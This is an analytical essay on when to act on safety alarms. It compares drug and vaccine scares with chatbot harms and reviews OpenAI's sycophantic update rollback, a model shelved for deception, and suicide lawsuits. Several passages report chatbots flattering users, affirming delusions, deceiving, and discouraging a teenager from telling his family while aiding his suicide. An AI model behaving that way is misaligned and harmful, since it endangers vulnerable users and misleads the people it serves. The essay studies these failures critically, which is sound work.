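Intussusception is not extremely rare. About 51 in every 100,000 American infants developed it each year without the vaccine, so after 1.5 million doses the number of cases to expect within a week by coincidence was:

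1,500,000 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 15

The database contained slightly fewer cases than coincidence alone would produce. A company that required an excess over the background rate would not have acted, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine. Its officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. Most of the infants had become ill after their first dose, which coincidence would not explain. The trials before approval had also found five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 who received a placebo. These were too few to prove anything, but they suggested that the vaccine raised the risk, as did early results from two further studies.

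A large study later confirmed the suspicion. Intussusception was more than 20 times as likely 3 to 14 days after the first dose, or roughly one additional case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. Withdrawal may not have been the right response everywhere, though. Rotavirus was then killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. No replacement was available until 2006.

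Regulators took a more reversible measure with Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause after six women, one of whom had died, developed clots in the veins of the brain within about two weeks of vaccination. Such clots affect perhaps ten people in a million each year, so two or three cases might have occurred by chance in the two weeks after 6.8 million doses. But these women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form, and that combination was extremely rare. European doctors had just described the same pattern after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, and had found antibodies that could explain it.

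Besides protecting new patients, the pause alerted doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Once doctors began looking, they found more cases, and the total had reached 15 by 23 April, when the agencies ended the pause and added a warning. By the spring of 2022 there had been 60 cases and nine deaths, and the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different one.

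The vaccine's reputation did not recover when the agencies lifted the pause. In a KFF poll that April, fewer than half of American adults were confident that the vaccine was safe. Americans received about 6.8 million Janssen doses in the six weeks before the pause and only about 12 million in the year after it. Contamination at a Baltimore factory had also ruined millions of doses, and other vaccines were plentiful by then, so the pause was not the only reason for the slowdown.

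The pause's effect on vaccination as a whole is harder to establish. The daily number of COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States peaked at almost exactly the time of the pause and then fell. But Janssen's vaccine accounted for less than 5% of doses, and the people most eager for a vaccine had mostly been vaccinated already. The number would probably have started to fall within weeks anyway.

### A fault that engineers could find in the device

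The Guidant case began in March 2005, when a 21-year-old student with an inherited heart condition collapsed and died while cycling in Utah. His implanted defibrillator should have shocked his heart back into rhythm, but engineers who examined it found that it had short-circuited during the attempted shock.

Interpreting this case did not require a background rate. People with his condition sometimes die suddenly, so the death alone would have been weak evidence of a defect, but a short-circuited defibrillator is defective whatever happens to the patient. Because the insulation that failed was part of the design, every device built the same way was suspect.

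Guidant had discovered the problem in 2002 and corrected it in new devices, but it kept selling older ones from stock and did not tell doctors or patients. By the time the student died, the company had records of 25 similar failures. His cardiologists, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, urged it to warn other doctors, but it did so only in May 2005, when *The New York Times* was about to publish the story. A recall followed in June, and Guidant later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over what it had failed to report to the FDA.

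Twenty-six failures among about 26,000 devices is one in 1,000, although the true rate was probably higher, because a defibrillator can be broken for months before anyone notices. Doctors faced a difficult decision about how to respond. A Canadian survey covered 2,915 patients whose defibrillators were subject to safety advisories around that time, from Guidant and other makers. Surgeons replaced the device in 533 of them. Thirty-one of those patients needed another operation because of complications, and two died. Only three malfunctions of the kind the advisories described were confirmed among all 2,915 patients, and none caused harm.

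Replacing every suspect defibrillator could easily have killed more people than it saved. Guidant used this argument to justify saying nothing, but it is a bad argument because a warning does not oblige anyone to operate. A cardiologist who knew about the fault could test the device, replace it in the patients most likely to need a shock, and stop implanting old stock in new patients. These measures carried very different risks, and Guidant treated an objection to replacing every device as an objection to all of them.

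### A harm that case reports could not reveal

Rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999 for arthritis and other pain. It was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, as intended, but it also raised the risk of heart attacks. Individual doctors had almost no chance of noticing that increase.

In the trial that led to its withdrawal, patients taking rofecoxib had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 people a year, compared with 0.78 among those taking a placebo. Consider a doctor with 50 patients on the drug. Over a year, the expected number of events would be:

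Without any effect of the drug: 50 × 0.78 ÷ 100 = 0.39

With the effect: 50 × 1.5 ÷ 100 = 0.75

The doctor would most likely see one event or none in either case. Many of these patients were elderly, and a heart attack at that age needs no special explanation. McBride, by contrast, saw severe abnormalities in about one exposed baby in five.

The first strong evidence that rofecoxib harmed the heart came from a trial of about 8,000 people, published in 2000, in which heart attacks were several times as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, another painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. It withdrew rofecoxib only in September 2004, when a comparison with placebo ruled out that explanation. By then about 80 million people had taken the drug. An FDA scientist, David Graham, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of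 serious heart disease in the United States. Even if his estimate was ten times too high, the number of cases would be similar to the number of children thalidomide harmed. Rofecoxib may therefore have harmed more people than thalidomide did, even though it produced no memorable cases.

### Which of these features AI cases have

The main difference between quick, correct alarms and doubtful ones was how rare the condition was without the product. Phocomelia, vaginal cancer in young women, and clots with low platelets were all rare. Psychosis and suicide are more like heart attacks, which often occur without the product. The best-known false alarms, over Bendectin and the MMR vaccine, also concerned conditions that often have other causes. Among the AI cases, only the Seattle man's bromide poisoning is similarly rare.

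Timing is a weaker guide with chatbots as well. The infants who received RotaShield fell ill within days of a dose, whereas the Danish man became manic over eight weeks. Venning suggested that an alarm is unlikely to be false if the cases arise mostly at high doses. Reports about chatbots do tend to involve very heavy users, but these users, unlike a doctor's patients, set their own dose, so the heavy use could be a result of the illness.

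AI cases have more in common with Venning's reports of predictable harm. A sycophantic model could plausibly strengthen a delusion, and the *JAMA Psychiatry* test supports this. But several of the suspicions that nobody confirmed also had a plausible mechanism, so this should raise the company's estimate but not settle the matter. A rechallenge would be more persuasive, but Ms A's relapse was not a clean one because she had also lost sleep and changed her medicines beforehand. On this evidence, the four reports of psychosis belong with Venning's 19 unsupported suspicions, of which about a third proved right.

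The defibrillator is the closest precedent for the separate question of how a chatbot behaves. Engineers could open the student's device and find the fault, and a developer can look for one by replaying a conversation. The comparison is imperfect, because a short circuit is always a defect, while people can disagree about whether a reply was too agreeable. A defibrillator's failure during a cardiac arrest is also far more clearly connected to the death than a chatbot is to a suicide. But if the company replays the father's transcripts and finds that its chatbot regularly ignores suicidal messages, it will know of a fault that nobody outside the company knows about, much as Guidant did in 2002, and unlike Guidant it can repair every copy without surgery.

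## What false alarms have cost

A developer may do harm by acting on a mistaken suspicion, even if it can easily repair every copy of its chatbot. False alarms about medicines have hurt people in several ways. Some patients lost a drug that was helping them, and others replaced one with something more dangerous. Some stopped believing what doctors and officials told them afterwards. Researchers also spent time on harmless products that they could have spent on harmful ones. Hospital and birth records give a fair idea of the medical harm, but lost trust and diverted effort are much harder to measure.

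### A safe drug that disappeared for 30 years

McBride used false data to try to implicate Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. Women took it in as many as 33 million pregnancies before its withdrawal in 1983, according to *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default* (Neutel and Johansen, 1995). *Bendectin* (Brent, 1995) calculates that 30 million pregnancies would produce about 10,000 babies with missing or shortened limbs and 240,000 with malformed hearts without any of the mothers taking the drug. Thousands of families could therefore sincerely blame Bendectin even if it caused no defects.

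Large studies found no link between Bendectin and birth defects. *Bendectin and birth defects* (McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, 1994) pooled 27 of them and found that babies exposed in the first three months of pregnancy were 0.95 times as likely as other babies to have a malformation (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). Brent and Lamm both testified for the defence in Bendectin lawsuits, but the studies they reviewed came from many research groups.

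Single studies could still look alarming. Brent describes a study of 31,564 newborns in California in which researchers checked 58 kinds of malformation and found three significantly more common after exposure to Bendectin. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about three (58 × 0.05 = 2.9). A chatbot company that checked dozens of possible harms would get false alarms in the same way.

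The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling Bendectin in June 1983. It blamed bad publicity and the burden of litigation, according to the FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale* (1999). Neutel and Johansen found that Canadian hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy, per 1,000 live births, were 37% higher in 1983 than in the previous three years, and 50% higher in 1984. American admissions rose by similar amounts. The extra hospital care between 1983 and 1987 cost roughly $16 million in Canada and $73 million in the United States. *Bendectin and birth defects. II* (Kutcher, Engle and colleagues, 2003) found a larger American effect, a doubling of the hospitalisation rate. Neither group found an offsetting fall in birth defects.

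These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else may have contributed to the rise. But one would expect more admissions for vomiting when a widely used treatment for it disappears, and the estimates leave out women who were ill at home or missed work.

In principle, Merrell Dow could have reversed its decision, because the FDA had not banned the drug. But American women had to wait until April 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination under the name Diclegis, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*. A company that removed a chatbot feature after a death might be just as slow to restore it, even with good evidence that the feature was harmless. If the company did restore it, the next bereaved family could tell a court that the company had once thought it dangerous.

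The alarm also took up a great deal of researchers' time. Brent thought that scientists had studied no other drug more thoroughly as a possible cause of birth defects. Nobody knows what they would have found by studying other drugs instead.

### A vaccine scare whose cost came 15 years later

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British gastroenterologist, and his colleagues published a report on 12 children in the *Lancet*, suggesting that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine could lead to autism. The report was fraudulent. Wakefield had chosen the children selectively, and lawyers for parents suing vaccine manufacturers had paid for some of his research, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. Large studies, including a Danish one of 657,461 children cited in *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, found no link. The *Lancet* retracted the report in 2010.

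By then many parents had refused the vaccine. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* describes a British cohort in which uptake fell from 93% in 1993–1998 to 87% in 1999–2004, so the share of unvaccinated children nearly doubled, from 7% to 13%. *Measles resurgence in England* reports a larger fall in national coverage, to below 80%. The target for preventing the spread of measles is 95%.

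Local figures suggest that publicity caused at least some of this. After the *South Wales Evening Post* ran a three-month campaign questioning the vaccine, uptake in its area fell significantly compared with the local average, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. The same review attributes a steep rise in measles in 2013 to adolescents who had missed the vaccine between 1998 and 2003. The retraction three years earlier had not made up for those missed vaccinations, so health services had to find and vaccinate 10- to 16-year-olds in a special campaign.

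Parents who turned the vaccine down often said health professionals had not given them unbiased information. *Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* reports that some disbelieved government sources or suspected that doctors had personal reasons for promoting the vaccine. These answers don't show whether the scare caused the distrust or whether distrustful parents were more likely to believe the scare. Either way, official reassurance did little to persuade people who doubted the officials, and a chatbot company that answers an alarm with its own unpublished data could get the same response.

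Britain's health authorities kept offering the vaccine, so a stricter threshold for official action would not have prevented any of this. Because the case series was fraudulent, it is also weak evidence of how often honest ones mislead people.

### Real risks that people heard about badly

Unlike the harms people feared from Bendectin and the MMR vaccine, the risk that Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned about in October 1995 was real. Three studies had suggested that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. About 1.5 million of Britain's 3 million pill users were taking third-generation pills, according to Hansard (1996), the record of parliamentary debates.

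Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, write that new evidence later disproved the finding. But the European Medicines Agency's estimates, which *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* reports along with a figure for pregnancy from a separate study, still show a difference:

| | Clots per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Not pregnant and not taking the pill | 2 |
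| Older pills | 5–7 |
| Third-generation pills | 9–12 |
| During pregnancy and just after birth | 20 |

If we take the middle of each range, moving all 1.5 million women to older pills would have prevented about 675 clots a year. Each woman who switched would have lowered her yearly risk by about one in 2,200, which sounds much less frightening than a doubled risk.

The official advice was to finish the current course and see a doctor about alternatives. But someone who had received the warning letter told broadcasters about it before it reached every doctor, according to a defence of the warning in The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*. Many women therefore heard the news before their doctors could advise them. A study reported in The Independent suggested that one in 20 pill users, or about 150,000 women, may have stopped taking the pill because of the warnings.

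Del Bono and colleagues measured the consequences by comparing conceptions before and after October 1995 with those in the same months a year earlier, to account for seasonal changes. Conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6–7%. There was no such jump in the same months of 1996 and 1997. Conceptions rose by 8–11% among women under 30, but by only 3% among those aged 36 and over, a rise that could be chance. Births increased most in the poorest areas.

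The harm came mainly from unplanned pregnancies, because a woman who stopped taking the pill and avoided pregnancy would have had the lowest risk of clots of all. Mansour and Szarewski (1999) describe a loss of confidence in the contraceptive pill in general, although the committee had told women on other pills not to worry. Waiting for stronger evidence would probably not have helped, since the committee already had three studies. Women needed to hear the size of the risk and which pill to take instead along with the warning.

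The American warning about antidepressants also rested on much more than case reports. In 2004 the FDA analysed placebo-controlled trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of those taking antidepressants and 2% of those taking a placebo, according to *The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)*. That is one additional case for every 50 young people treated. The FDA required a black box warning, its most prominent kind, and later extended it to adults under 25.

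None of the young people in the trials died, but by the rule of three, trials of this size could not rule out a risk of death as high as one in 1,500. They therefore could not settle whether the drugs caused or prevented deaths. Critics of the warning argue that it led doctors to prescribe fewer antidepressants and left more depressed teenagers untreated. According to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*, the warning reduced suicidal thinking and behaviour but increased deaths.

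Other researchers reject that account. The best-known study behind it linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to more suicides among the young, but *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* calls the association incorrect. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, conclude that the warning was justified. In a commentary on their paper, Goodman and Storch (2020) praise them for admitting that their own conclusions also rest mostly on correlational data. Wayne Goodman chaired the FDA committee that considered the warning.

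Comparing youth suicide rates with prescriptions has the same weakness as comparing them with chatbot use. This warning may have caused deaths, prevented them or made little difference, so it does not prove that warnings are either deadly or harmless.

### What users lose when a chatbot refuses or disappears

Some people say a chatbot helped them through a crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to one when their distress became overwhelming. A third said they had feared other people's judgement, and about as many had no friend or professional available. Of those surveyed, 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% went on to do something known to help, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to someone close to them. One respondent described the chatbot as a "life-saving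 bridge" until they could call their therapist in the morning.

None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One became more distressed because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. Helplines help people who call them, so the suggestion is worth making, but a chatbot that offers nothing else may leave a user with no help. The mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed preferred a gradual approach, in which the chatbot asks whom the user trusts and helps them work out what to say.

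The survey probably makes chatbots look more helpful than they are. Its respondents volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and it could not include anyone who had died or become too ill to answer. Only four respondents had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal.

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger group of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Three per cent, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* discusses this result alongside a test in which none of 29 chatbot agents responded adequately to a crisis. Both results could be right, because a lonely person may find comfort in replies that a clinician would judge inadequate. But neither survey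 had a comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these people would have recovered without a chatbot. The surveys also measured what users felt they had gained from conversations, which is only indirect evidence of what they would lose if the chatbot refused those conversations.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The episode shows how people react when a company takes a model away, although this was a product launch, not a response to a false alarm, and the suspicion that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic may well be correct.

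Users reacted so strongly to the removal of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning".

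OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used another OpenAI model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace it.

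These posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025. They leave out people who missed GPT-4o without posting about it, as well as people who were glad it was gone or didn't notice. The grief in the posts may mean that users lost something good for them, or that the model had made them unhealthily dependent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who treats such attachment as a safety concern in itself. The paper also says that, as of March 2026, no published study had measured whether GPT-4o's successors were colder.

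Counting posts can't show whether anyone became ill, relapsed or recovered after the removal. OpenAI could look for such effects much as Del Bono and colleagues did, because it knows the exact date each user lost the model. It could check whether signs of crisis became more or less common in the following weeks among people who had relied on GPT-4o, compared with similar people who had mostly used other models. People who left ChatGPT altogether would drop out of the data, and the removal may have hurt them most.

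Alerting a parent or the police carries different risks. Forty per cent of the crises in Ajmani and colleagues' survey began with a distressing event involving another person, often a partner or relative. One respondent was LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among people they described as homophobic and judgmental. An alert to the family could have revealed the secret this person most feared sharing. The respondents were adults and the survey did not ask about alerts, so this case illustrates a possible harm but does not show how often it occurs.

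A company that relied on a filter like the one in the earlier example, where only about 1% of flags were real cases, would often send mistaken alerts. Even a correct alert might discourage other users from confiding in the chatbot, and some of them may be telling nobody else. A company that sends alerts should therefore count the mistaken ones and ask the people involved what happened next.

### Why undoing a change does not undo its effects

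A company can restore an old system prompt in hours, but that doesn't help a suicidal user who gave up on the chatbot the week before.

Even a tiny effect of this kind could change the company's decision. If the invented chatbot's users resembled ChatGPT's, 0.15% of them, or 450,000 people, would show signs of suicidal planning each week. Suppose that the new prompt, which the company wrote to stop the chatbot affirming delusions, also makes it more abrupt with these users, and that this leads to one additional severe harm per million of them each week. Over 26 weeks, that would be:

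450,000 × 26 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 12 severe harms

The downside of the prompt change would rise from 2 to about 14, so the change would be justified only if the chance that the signal is real were above about 70%, rather than 10%. Since that chance is 17.4%, the company should then leave the old prompt in place. If the new prompt instead prevented one harm per million, it would be worth keeping even if the reports of psychosis were a false alarm. No company would notice a difference of one in a million from complaints.

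Replaying recorded crisis conversations would show whether a prompt makes the chatbot brusque or repetitive, but not what users do after they close the app. The company could also apply the new instructions only when a conversation shows signs of delusion, which would leave most suicidal users unaffected.

The Janssen vaccine's reputation after the pause suggests that lost trust is harder to repair than a prompt. Changing the product quietly avoids a public alarm but can also create distrust. In September 2025 OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu counted thousands of posts objecting to interventions like this one, and the most common theme in the whole collection was how the company responded to users and whether they could trust it. The posts came from a protest movement, so they don't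 establish that ordinary users trusted OpenAI less.

False alarms also take staff time that can't be recovered. If the company's few clinicians spend a month on a cluster of reports that turns out to be coincidence, they have a month less for the father's transcripts.

A gradual release can at least limit how many people a mistake affects. If the company first gave its new prompt to a random 5% of users, only about 22,500 people a week with signs of suicidal planning would encounter it. That is far too few to detect one additional harm per million, but enough to learn whether people given the new prompt stop talking to the chatbot sooner or more often say they have told someone. Meanwhile, the other 95% would still have the old prompt and any faults in it.

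## What AI developers and regulators did after the first severe cases

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small share of its users before releasing it to everyone. The trial went well, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days of the full release because it made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out day by day the company's mistakes in releasing the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *The New York Times*' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

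### An update that passed its tests

To review a new version of a model, OpenAI runs it on sets of test questions, checks it for dangerous behaviour, and asks experienced staff to talk to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". It then runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one.

The version that OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, did well on the test questions. In the A/B test, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company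 had a specific fault to test for.

OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction and began releasing HH, a new version of ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April. It finished the release the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

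When OpenAI acted, nobody had shown that HH had made anyone ill. The company relied on two days of complaints and its own monitoring, and it used the quickest measure first.

However, the rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that OpenAI already considered too agreeable. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

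### Why the numbers looked good

An A/B test at OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and how much people use the product. Flattery can improve all three, so a more sycophantic model could score better on the test.

The training had a similar weakness, since OpenAI used user approval both to train HH and to judge the result. HH's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

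None of the tests that could block an OpenAI launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test for its own models in 2022. OpenAI's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but a model can answer one such question well and still agree with a user's delusions for weeks.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose 500,000 people had used HH for a week. At the background rate in the invented example, about three would have had a first psychotic episode anyway. If HH had doubled the risk, about six would have. OpenAI would probably have heard of none of them, and a person whose delusions the chatbot was affirming might well have given it a thumbs-up.

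OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call". On the threshold view it was, because delaying the update for a few weeks would have done users little harm, so a fairly small chance of a serious fault would have justified the delay. But the value of the testers' warning depends on how often they object to models that turn out to be fine. If they object to 80% of sycophantic models and 40% of good ones, an objection doubles the odds that a model is sycophantic, which would raise a 10% probability to only 18%. OpenAI could measure its testers' actual rates by recording their verdict before each launch and checking it a few months later.

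### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good. The second promise is harder to keep, because OpenAI would have to hold back a model that had done well in those tests.

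There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first of its promises. In May 2025 it said it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included several deception tests and a mental health test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that its own staff could not use GPT-6 Astra until the model had passed an alignment evaluation.

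Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it showed high levels of deception and tended not to check back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had voiced concerns.

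OpenAI gave up a lot by making this decision the day before its annual developer conference. The situation differed from April 2025, though, because the test results supported the researchers' worries. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests. The decision shows that bad alignment results can now stop a launch, but not what OpenAI would do if only its testers objected.

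Some of OpenAI's conduct in between suggests that usage figures still strongly influenced its decisions. In August 2025 it brought back GPT-4o within days of removing it, because users missed it. That October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Neither step broke the promise, which was about launches. The second promise remains unproven, because outsiders would probably not know if OpenAI had dropped a popular candidate because its testers disliked it.

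### Deaths, lawsuits and changes to the products

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a television character, and that the company had offered children a dangerous product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

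Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began in March to talk to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help in its final messages. OpenAI released HH, the version it later withdrew, two weeks after he died, so HH can't have played any part in his death.

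His parents sued that August, and their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. They alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT. These descriptions of the logs could both be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still undermine that advice in other messages.

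The two companies made a series of changes:

| Date | Measure | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a pop-up that points to a crisis line, and a notice after an hour's use | One death, described in one lawsuit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, and parental controls | A further lawsuit, from two Texas families |
| August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5, which validates users less, the default model | Users' emails and posts, the GPT-4o episode, and a study of heavy use |
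| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls and moves sensitive conversations to safer models | The Raine lawsuit, and signs that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 to respond better to distress | Clinicians' advice, and tests that the August version often failed |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat | Several more lawsuits, and questions from regulators |

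In a joint study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes, though their problems could have caused the heavy use.

Neither company waited for a rate of deaths or illness before making these changes, though they didn't act on the first sign of trouble either. Character.AI introduced its first measures eight months after Sewell Setzer's death, and OpenAI introduced parental controls more than five months after Adam Raine's. The companies may not have known about the deaths until the families sued, but they already had records of both users' conversations with the chatbots.

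Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was the most drastic of the six measures. The company cited concerns about how such chat might affect teenagers even if its filters worked perfectly. It had no published evidence of how often such effects occurred. But the company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, and they could still use other features. It also cut their chat time in stages over about four weeks, which gave teenagers who were attached to a character time to adjust.

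OpenAI published figures on how well its October 2025 update worked. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, the share of replies that failed to meet its standards fell from 23% for the August version of GPT-5 to 9% for the updated version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, it fell from 73% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and 39% fewer about other mental health emergencies. They agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies.

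The August version was supposed to be the safer model. OpenAI found out how often it failed and largely corrected the problem in about two months, without any statistics on illness. The company could presumably have run similar tests before the first lawsuit.

Reports continued after the update. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide six months later, in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. The death alone would be weak evidence about the update, because about 2,000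 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT played no part. If the logs match the allegations, though, ChatGPT continued to fail in a sustained way after OpenAI made changes designed to prevent this.

A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the number had grown to 33. The San Francisco Focal reports that the two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

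Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite suicides, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and allege that the company used sycophancy to make people dependent. Because the main accusation concerns what the company said and knew, a state may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

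### One injury and a suspended permit

California responded much faster to a single injury in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

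On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars throughout the country, and in November it recalled all 950 vehicles to change the software. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such collisions up to then was:

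5 million ÷ 100 million = 0.05

5 million ÷ 10 million = 0.5

To establish a reliable injury rate, Cruise's cars would have had to drive many times as far and injure several more people. The DMV could act without one because the car's recordings showed what the software had done, and every car in the fleet ran the same software. Suspension also inconvenienced the public little, since people in San Francisco had other ways to get around.

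The DMV had other reasons besides the injury. In August, it had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. It also accused Cruise of failing to disclose that the taxi had dragged the woman, and said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. Cruise hired lawyers to investigate, and they later found that its staff had tried to play the video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging.

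No chatbot company needs a permit that a regulator could suspend, and a chatbot's part in a suicide is much harder to judge than a car's part in an injury. But the DMV acted on a fault in the taxi's behaviour without having to settle whether the first driver or the taxi had done more harm. A chatbot's logs can reveal that kind of fault too.

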